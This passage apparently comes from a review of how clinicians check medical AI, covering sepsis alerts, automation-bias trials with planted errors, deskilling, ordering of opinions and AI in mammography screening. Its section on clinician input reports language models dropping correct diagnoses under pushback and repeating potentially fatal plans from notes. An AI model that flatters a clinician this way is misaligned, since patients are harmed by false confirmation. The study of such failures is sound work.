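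Suppose she goes to the bedside and looks for confusion and mottled skin, which the tool has no data on. If 60% of flagged patients with sepsis have these signs and 15% of those without it do, finding them raises the probability of sepsis to 57%, and not finding them lowers it to about 14%. This examination isn't a very good test, since it misses 40% of the patients with sepsis, but it is still much more useful than a flawless rereading of the chart.

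Even an independent check can be less useful if it is done too early. COMPOSER tries to predict sepsis up to four hours before it begins, when a patient may still look well. If the bedside signs appear in only 20% of patients who are about to develop sepsis, their absence lowers the probability of sepsis from 25% to 24%. A nurse who finds that the patient looks fine would therefore do better to check again in an hour than to dismiss the alert.

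A clinician also has to check whether the recommended action is safe, even if the alert is right. The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed was a reason not to give fluids, though it did not rule out sepsis.

### Explanations as a guide to checking

Many tools list the factors behind a score, and a clinician can use that list to decide what to check. If an alert rests mainly on a high breathing rate, a nurse can count the patient's breaths. The list itself can't confirm the score, because it comes from the same data and model.

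Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, studied how clinicians use lists of the factors behind an alert. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that can predict deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The clinicians saw two patients whose deterioration the prototype had predicted correctly. For each patient, two explanation methods gave different lists of the three main factors behind the prediction. For one patient, only one list included the vital sign that had triggered the alarm. For the other, both lists included it but ranked it differently.

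The clinicians did not much mind the conflict. A senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Six of the 14 said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to staff to work out what was wrong. Taking such an alert seriously is reasonable when it only prompts someone to see the patient, but a wrong explanation is more dangerous when it leads to treatment. One senior doctor would trust the tool to list the patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

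The interviews included only correct predictions, so they could not show whether explanations help clinicians reject a false alert, which is the main purpose of checking. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as users become familiar with it. But they interviewed each clinician only once, and none of the 14 was using AI-driven decision support at work, so this conclusion describes what clinicians expect.

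An older experiment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), did include wrong predictions. In it, 457 American clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians also saw an overlay on the chest X-ray that marked the areas behind the prediction. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time.

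| AI prediction | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points lost with the biased models, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An overlay that marks an irrelevant part of the image should be a warning, but the clinicians had to recognise it as one, and few doctors use this type of display every day.

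Explanations from language models are easier to read, and their format affects how accurate physicians are. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which physicians interpreted radiology cases with help from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were about 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A plain answer raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of alternative diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was clearly distinguishable from zero. The list's weak result is surprising because weighing alternatives is standard practice in diagnosis. Perhaps physicians find it easier to spot a bad step in an argument than to choose between several plausible answers. But average accuracy can also rise because physicians accept more right answers, even if they don't catch more wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes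 that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Two randomised trials by Qazi and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors in a language model's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the earlier one, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional sources. Half had access to error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the participants' groups graded the answers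 on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, three of which had planted errors. If the physicians lost marks only on those three, their reasoning scores on them fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been larger among those who read the bad advice. The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, longer than many clinicians can spend on an alert, and had recently been trained in this task.

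The trial found that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice. Because it had no group working without AI, it cannot show whether physicians do worse with a sometimes faulty assistant than with none. The planted errors also make ChatGPT look less reliable than it may be on such cases.

Subtler manipulation may be almost impossible to notice. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians worked through written cases from neurological intensive care. When the researchers steered the AI's advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

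In the later trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to help physicians decide when to doubt the AI's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes how they randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in both groups. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its advice on each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models from different families.

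The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the loss in the first trial, but the comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians. The trial can't separate the effects of the nudge's two parts. The traffic light is the more likely cause, because the benchmark score is the same for every case and physicians can't use it to identify which three recommendations are wrong.

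The light gave physicians information they lacked, because it came from models other than the one that gave the advice. But the test probably overstates how well the light works, because the researchers planted the errors and nothing would lead the other models to make the same ones. When ChatGPT gets a hard case wrong on its own, models trained on similar material may well make the same mistake and show a green light. A test on natural errors would be more informative, and would also show how often a green light stops physicians from checking.

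Ordinary use may be less worrying than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, checked whether physicians were copying a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't, and the two groups' test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot mostly suggested what the physicians would have written anyway. The comparison also doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

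### Watching an AI agent work

Some language models, which developers call agentic AI, can search the literature, run clinical calculators or analyse an image while working on a case, and can show the user each step. Seeing the steps should make checking easier, because a physician can open the guideline the model found instead of judging only the model's reasoning.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. Three American physicians assessed the output on 315 cases that required an image to answer, mostly from examinations and textbooks. In one case, a young woman with a very fast heartbeat also had poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard drug. With tools, it searched the guidelines for a conflict between adenosine and asthma,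 then changed its recommendation to verapamil, the reference answer.

The physicians preferred the reasoning of the model with tools in 84% of cases, and in nearly 90% of those about treatment. In 119 of the 265 cases where they preferred it, the main reason was that it cited literature or guidelines. In 69 the main reason was that it pointed to the relevant part of the image, and in 66 that it corrected itself. In 21 of the 50 cases where they rejected its reasoning, it repeated itself without making progress, and in 15 it found real evidence but misapplied it. A physician who checks only that a cited guideline exists will miss this last kind of error.

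The physicians also ranked the three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt each one. Yan and colleagues counted ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance, and ranking a correct answer second or third as aversion.

| | Tools on | Tools off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of 315 | 110 | 70 |
| Wrong answers ranked first (over-reliance) | 49 (23.9%) | 67 (27.4%) |
| Correct answers ranked lower (aversion) | 5 (4.6%) | 37 (52.9%) |

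Each percentage is a share of either a model's wrong answers or its correct answers. The physicians ranked 154 of the tool-using model's answers first, and 49 of those, about a third, were wrong.

These figures measure reliance poorly because the physicians had to put one answer first in every case. If all three answers were wrong, the top one still counted as over-reliance, even if the physician would have used none of them. When two models gave the correct answer, only one could come first, and the other counted as aversion, as if the physician distrusted it. That could explain much of the 52.9%, since the model without tools was often ranked against a better version of the same model.

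The study also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the tools. The model with tools was right more often, so physicians may have preferred it because its answers were better. Researchers could separate these effects by giving every physician the same answers and hiding the steps from half of them. Even with tools and up to five answers per case, the model was right in only 35% of cases, as marked by another language model.

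### Whether the clinician can be the failsafe

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, May 2026) argues against relying on clinicians to catch AI errors. It begins with a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's output could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and the specialist may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

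The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this assumes people already short of time and attention can both care for patients and reliably correct complex systems whose workings they can't see. They argue that this moves responsibility for safety from the developer to the doctor. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, an article by the consultancy Hardian Health, likewise argues that manufacturers have come to rely too heavily on a sensible safety check. According to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in The Lancet that review often shrinks to a cursory approval under time pressure.

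Experiments support the claim that people are unreliable at catching AI errors. In the Barrett's oesophagus trial, endoscopists ended with the right answer in only 36% of the decisions where the AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced, even though the images contained everything they needed to catch the error.

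A check that catches a third or half of the errors is still worth having, but it can't be the only protection. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises work that lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. A nurse who must clear an alert in 30 seconds lacks the time to assess it, even if she has the authority to challenge it.

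Others doubt that clinicians should check every output. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can outperform people who use the same systems on complex reasoning tasks, though it accepts that such tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. When AI alone outperforms doctors who use it, their corrections do more harm than good on average. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately.

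One option is to save thorough checks for risky outputs. In the Hindustan Times, physician Rajiva Gupta gives the example of UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025 to give insulin doses to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits in advance, and the system may withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. One careful check of the limits replaces hundreds of small ones, but an error in them will then affect every dose. Hospitals also need to be careful about what they call low risk. If a system wrongly reports that a patient is fine, sepsis or a cancer can go untreated, yet such reports seem to need little checking because nobody has to act on them.

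Automated checks, such as the traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, are another option. They can examine every output without fatigue, while a busy doctor has time for only a few. They suit errors that can be defined in advance, like a missing value or a blurred scan. Errors involving an unusual patient are harder to catch, because the checking software may have no more information about that patient than the tool has.

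Better interfaces could make the clinician's own check quicker. Ten of the 14 clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted data such as trends in vital signs, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional. A tool could meet all these requests by showing the last 12 hours of readings beside the score, with the reasons one click away. These changes would not remove the imbalance in the thyroid example, where agreeing with the AI takes less paperwork than disagreeing. A hospital could reduce that imbalance by asking for a brief reason whether clinicians agree or disagree.

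### Losing the skill that checking needs

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that oversight is meaningful only if the clinician can proceed safely when the system is unavailable. Regular use of AI may undermine this ability. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous.

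The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. One possible reason is that endoscopists who get used to seeing a box around each growth search less actively when there is no box.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the AI. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been busier. Three months is also a short time for people who had done thousands of these examinations to lose a skill. A change in attention seems more likely, and might be easier to reverse.

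If the effect is real, a hospital could easily miss it. Suppose the AI finds 85 of every 100 adenomas, and an endoscopist finds 70% of those the AI misses. Together they miss between four and five. If the endoscopist's rate falls by about a fifth, as it did in Poland, to 55%, they miss between six and seven. The hospital would hardly notice such a small change while the AI was running. On a day when the AI was switched off, the endoscopist would miss 45 of every 100 adenomas instead of 30.

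Since the Polish study, concern has spread to language models and to trainees, who may never acquire the skill. Direct evidence is still scarce. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who treat a model as an answer engine may form fewer hypotheses, but it draws partly on opinion pieces and surveys. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* found that 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses more accurately after using a chatbot. This result measures their performance with help, and they might do no better on the next case without it. They might even do worse if the chatbot did the work they needed to practise.

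Hospitals can check for the problem by scheduling some sessions without the tool and tracking what staff find. These sessions would also give staff practice, but the patients examined in them would miss any benefit the AI brings. So for a tool that finds many growths, testing staff on recorded cases with known answers would be safer.

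## AI as a first or second opinion

Working some sessions without the AI tool keeps clinicians in practice. A hospital can also protect their judgement in each case by deciding whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first, and whether either is shown the other's answer beforehand.

### Three possible orders

The AI gives a first opinion when the clinician sees its output before forming a view, as when a sepsis warning appears for a patient nobody was worried about. It gives a second opinion when the clinician commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, and may then revise their own. In an independent design, the clinician and the AI each answer without access to the other's answer. If the answers match, the decision stands, and if they differ, the clinician can reconsider or a colleague can decide.

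A second reader catches fewer of the first reader's mistakes when the two tend to make the same ones. Suppose two readers each miss 20% of cancers. If their errors are independent, both miss the same 4% of cancers (20% of 20%), so the second reader catches 80% of the first reader's misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 12%, and the second reader catches only 40% of the first reader's misses. For two readers with the same miss rate p and a correlation of r, the share that both miss is p² + r × p × (1 − p), which is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 in the second case.

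Two readers' errors can correlate because some cancers are faint enough for anyone to miss, because both readers rely on the same wrong information, or because one reader saw the other's answer and went along with it. Changing the order of opinions can prevent only the last of these.

Two readers whose errors are independent also produce more false alarms between them than two who tend to make the same errors. If each wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients and the hospital acts on either flag, it will act on 19% of healthy patients when the errors are independent and 14.5% when their correlation is 0.5. Unless the hospital has a good way to settle disagreements, the extra cancers it finds will come with more unnecessary tests.

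### A trial of both orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. It gave its own diagnoses and next steps, then listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the doctors answered using ordinary sources such as Google or PubMed, then gave the AI their answers and revised them after seeing its response.

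| | Average score | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI | 75% | 146 |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 146 |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 108 |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 |

Doctors did better with the AI whether it gave the first or second opinion. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient's care, and this difference was statistically significant.

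This is weak evidence for putting the AI first. The AI scored higher than the doctors did without it, so any arrangement that led them to copy it more would have raised their scores. A trial would need more cases in which the AI is wrong to show whether putting it first makes doctors miss its errors. The groups also differed in how they received the synthesis, which appeared automatically when the doctor went first but was optional when the AI did.

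Among the doctors who gave their own opinion first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's opinion. Yet 96% of doctors in one group and 97% in the other said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Everett and colleagues did not report whether confidence rose less in the cases where scores fell, which would matter more for a patient than the overall figures.

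### Deference when the AI goes first

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Columbia University, tested the order of opinions with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In its experiments, 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians each judged 12 photographs of skin conditions. The public had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles, while the physicians had the harder task of naming the disease. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's answer first or to answer alone first, and to get one of four kinds of output, from a bare prediction to an explanation written by a language model. Everyone answered twice, once with the AI's answer visible and once without it.

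The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on images that the AI got right. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI gave its opinion first, though the difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in those who saw the language model's explanations.

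*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's biomedical informatics department, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. It also says that whether the AI's opinion came first or second mattered almost as much as who was judging. That is too strong, because by the end of the second round accuracy did not differ between the two orders in either population. The 153 physicians were also spread over eight combinations of order and output, or about 19 per combination, so a 19-point increase amounts to three or four physicians.

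The measure of deference also works poorly for physicians, who named the right disease only 11.5% of the time without help. A physician who ignored the AI completely would get two images both wrong about 78% of the time, and would usually count as deferential if the AI was wrong on only those two. Both orders have this problem, so it can't explain a difference between them, but it makes the percentages hard to interpret. Because physicians' accuracy was so low to begin with, it had little room to fall, which also weakens the finding that wrong advice barely affected it.

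Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. There is little evidence that this improves accuracy, but it leaves a record of what the clinician thought unaided, which a hospital can use to see whether the AI is correcting mistakes or causing them. Mock jurors also found fault less often with a radiologist who had read the scan alone first.

### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

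An AI's opinion can be less independent when the clinician goes first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who went first pasted their answers into the system, which had been instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

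In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models. The versions of a model differed in how much it reasoned before answering. They gave each version 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first without and then with a clinician's notes. The expert notes included the correct diagnosis in a list of possibilities. The misleading notes left it out and suggested next steps that an inexperienced clinician might take.

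When the models were given a clinician's expert notes, the share of their answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the notes rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 versions improved. With misleading notes, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often, and the fall was significant in 14 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

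These averages may overstate the benefit of sharing notes with an AI, because the gain comes from cases where the clinician has already thought of the right diagnosis, and some of it is the model repeating what it read. The notes make the AI less likely to supply the right diagnosis when the clinician has not thought of it, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

The AI can also repeat bad plans from the notes. Of the next steps that expert reviewers had judged potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. When the AI repeats a clinician's own plan, the clinician may take it as confirmation.

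The researchers then argued with the models, defending the right diagnosis when a model had chosen the wrong one and a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen the right one.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

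If GPT-4o agrees with a doctor after an argument, its agreement is almost no evidence that the doctor is right, because it gives way about equally often when the doctor is wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio, the measure used in the earlier worked example, of about 1.03. GPT-5's agreement is better evidence, but the model rejects most good corrections. Newer models may behave differently, so a hospital would have to repeat these tests whenever it changed models.

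Telling the AI that the clinician is unsure also helped. When the researchers added this statement to misleading notes, GPT-5 regained the 10 points of accuracy it had lost when run without reasoning, and expert notes remained as useful as before. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues advise getting the AI's opinion before giving it the clinician's.

Software can let clinicians answer first, as advised, and still keep their opinions from influencing the AI, by running the AI on the case without the clinician's opinion and hiding the result until the clinician has entered an answer. This separation is harder to maintain on a ward than in an experiment, because the AI may read notes that already contain the doctor's opinion, such as "probable pneumonia".

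### A second clinician as tie-breaker

Once the clinician and the AI have answered independently, someone has to settle their disagreements. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose having a second person break the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. If they agree, their answer stands. If two clinicians and an AI are each right 80% of the time and err independently, this procedure is right about 90% of the time.

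The researchers tested the idea by reanalysing ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions. Four were medical, two on skin cancer and two on bowel growths, and the others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos. They combined answers that people had given without AI and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The tie-breaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

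The gain came from the cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Right answer when the person decided after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Right answer when a second person broke the tie | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice after giving their own answer mostly kept that answer, as the endoscopists in the Barrett's oesophagus trial did. Tie-breakers have no earlier answer to keep, so they side with the AI far more often, which helps when the AI is right but adds errors when it is wrong. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breakers agreed with it more than half the time, even though they had not seen anyone else's answer. Some cases evidently misled the AI and both people, and changing the order in which they give their answers cannot prevent that.

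With the rates in the table, tie-breaking is more accurate if the AI is right in more than about 47% of its disagreements with clinicians. In these data it was right in about 62%. Most alerts from a typical sepsis tool are false, so having a nurse who doubts an alert call a colleague to break the tie could produce more mistakes than leaving the decision to the nurse. But staff who expect false alarms may be harder to mislead than the people in these experiments.

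Tie-breaking also takes time, since a second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to senior clinicians, who would see only the disputed cases. In their data, people gained more from a highly accurate tie-breaker than from the AI's advice, but did worse with an inaccurate one. A hospital might still want a second clinician for ethical reasons, but for accuracy it should choose that person carefully.

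The reanalysis doesn't show how a tie-breaker would behave on a ward. The people whose answers broke the ties did not know there was a dispute. When a junior doctor phones a consultant about an alert, the consultant knows there is a dispute and will probably hear the junior's opinion first. To keep the consultant's judgement independent, the junior would have to describe the patient without giving their own opinion or the AI's.

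### Breast screening

Breast screening programmes used independent second opinions long before they had AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in many programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) without conferring. If they disagree, the scan may go to another radiologist for arbitration or to a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss it. The programme then recalls the woman for more tests or tells her that the scan was clear.

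Double reading still misses cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Double reading also needs many radiologists, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries are short of them. AI could therefore replace a reader or join two readers as a third opinion.

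In MASAI, a Swedish trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists for most mammograms. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. If that figure counts readings, two radiologists read the mammograms of about 12% of the women in the AI group.

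The German study, PRAIM, kept both radiologists and added AI. It took place in ordinary screening, where radiologists chose whether to use the software. The AI labelled some scans as normal before anyone had read them. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed a warning prompting the radiologist to look again. The AI therefore gave the first opinion on some scans and the second on others.

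In a third study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan that only the AI had flagged went to the consensus conference.

| Study | Radiologists per scan | What they see of the AI's opinion while reading | What happens if the AI suspects cancer and the radiologist doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One, or two for a score of 10 | Marks on suspicious areas | The radiologist decides, with a second reader only for a score of 10 |
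| PRAIM | Two | Labels on scans that the AI considers normal | A warning asks the radiologist to look again |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two | Nothing | The consensus conference discusses the scan |

In all three studies, screening with AI detected at least as many cancers as screening without it. In MASAI, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. In PRAIM, the detection rate was about 18% higher with AI, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was about 20% higher. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, also includes these figures. PRAIM's figures are less certain than MASAI's because radiologists may have used AI for different kinds of scans from those they read without it. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI detected at least as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence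 interval 1.00 to 1.09).

MASAI's final results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has failed to detect them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial tested whether reading with AI was non-inferior, meaning no worse than double reading by more than a margin set in advance, and found that it was. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity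 was 98.5% in both groups.

The rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit of AI. The trial counts a cancer as missed only if it appears as an interval cancer, so sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have caused harm. With the other group scaled to the same size, the AI group had roughly 74 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing slowly enough for the next screening to find them in time. The expert panel argues that most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. If the panel is right, later screening rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group, particularly advanced ones.

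Even so, replacing most second readers with AI in the MASAI trial did not detectably increase missed cancers. This is stronger evidence than the experiments with written cases, because the trial involved real patients and followed them for two years. It also shows that a second opinion doesn't always have to be strictly independent, since the radiologists could see the AI's marks. The trial did not test whether they would have detected more cancers by reading the scans before seeing the marks, or fewer because they would have overlooked things the marks drew their attention to.

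Norwegian data suggest that AI and screening programmes tend to miss the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had detected, but only 45.0% of interval cancers, which screening had not detected. It therefore gave a lower score to about 13% of the first group and 55% of the second. These figures are close to those in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, where the second reader misses 10% of the cancers the first reader catches and 60% of those the first reader misses. The comparison is rough, because some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening and no reader could have found them. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the detected cancers but only 44.5% of interval cancers. The update made the AI better at finding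 cancers that radiologists had already found, which is useful if it replaces a reader but adds little if it provides a second opinion.

### What patients make of disagreement

Patients may see both opinions. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), asked 1,606 American adults to imagine they had been scanned for lung cancer, and randomly assigned each of them one of four versions. In three versions, the radiologist put the risk of cancer at 1–2% and recommended another scan in six months. One of these had no AI, in another the AI agreed, and in the third the AI put the risk at 5–15% and recommended more tests immediately. In the fourth version, it was the radiologist who recommended immediate tests.

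| | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Would follow the radiologist's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| AI agreed | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist wanted more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist wanted less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 47.9% |

Agreement from the AI did not raise confidence, and disagreement lowered it only when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI. People in that group also rated the radiologist lower as a provider (6.8 out of 10, compared with about 7.5 in the other groups), so they did not merely want another test.

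The reaction is partly reasonable. Participants did not know how accurate the AI or the radiologist was, and someone who hears estimates of both 1% and 10% may sensibly want to find out which is right. Real patients might respond differently, particularly if they know the doctor or can ask why the readings differ. But if they respond the same way, a radiologist who overrules a false alarm risks losing the patient's confidence, while one who orders an unnecessary test does not. Patients would then add to the legal pressure on clinicians to follow an AI that suspects cancer. Madanay and colleagues did not include a version in which a second radiologist reviewed the scan and agreed that the patient could wait, so it is unclear whether another human opinion would restore the patient's confidence.

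## Rules for settling a disagreement between clinician and AI

Ethicists have discussed two simple rules for settling a disagreement between a clinician and an AI, that the clinician should defer to the AI or should overrule it. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2022) proposed a less simple rule, which is to bring in another physician only when the first one and the AI disagree.

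*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) compares all three rules using an invented case. A 75-year-old comes to the emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast pulse. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Clots in the lung can kill, and the usual treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing. But anticoagulants make bleeding more likely, and this patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. Guidelines do not settle whether such small clots need treatment.

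A hospital has used an AI, PE-TER, for over five years, and its recommendations are about as good as clinicians'. For one patient, it recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and worried about anticoagulants after a bad experience with them. The patient gets the full dose if clinicians must always defer to the AI, and monitoring if they must always overrule it. Kempt and Nagel's rule has Dr Parker call a colleague for a second opinion.

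### Deferring to the AI

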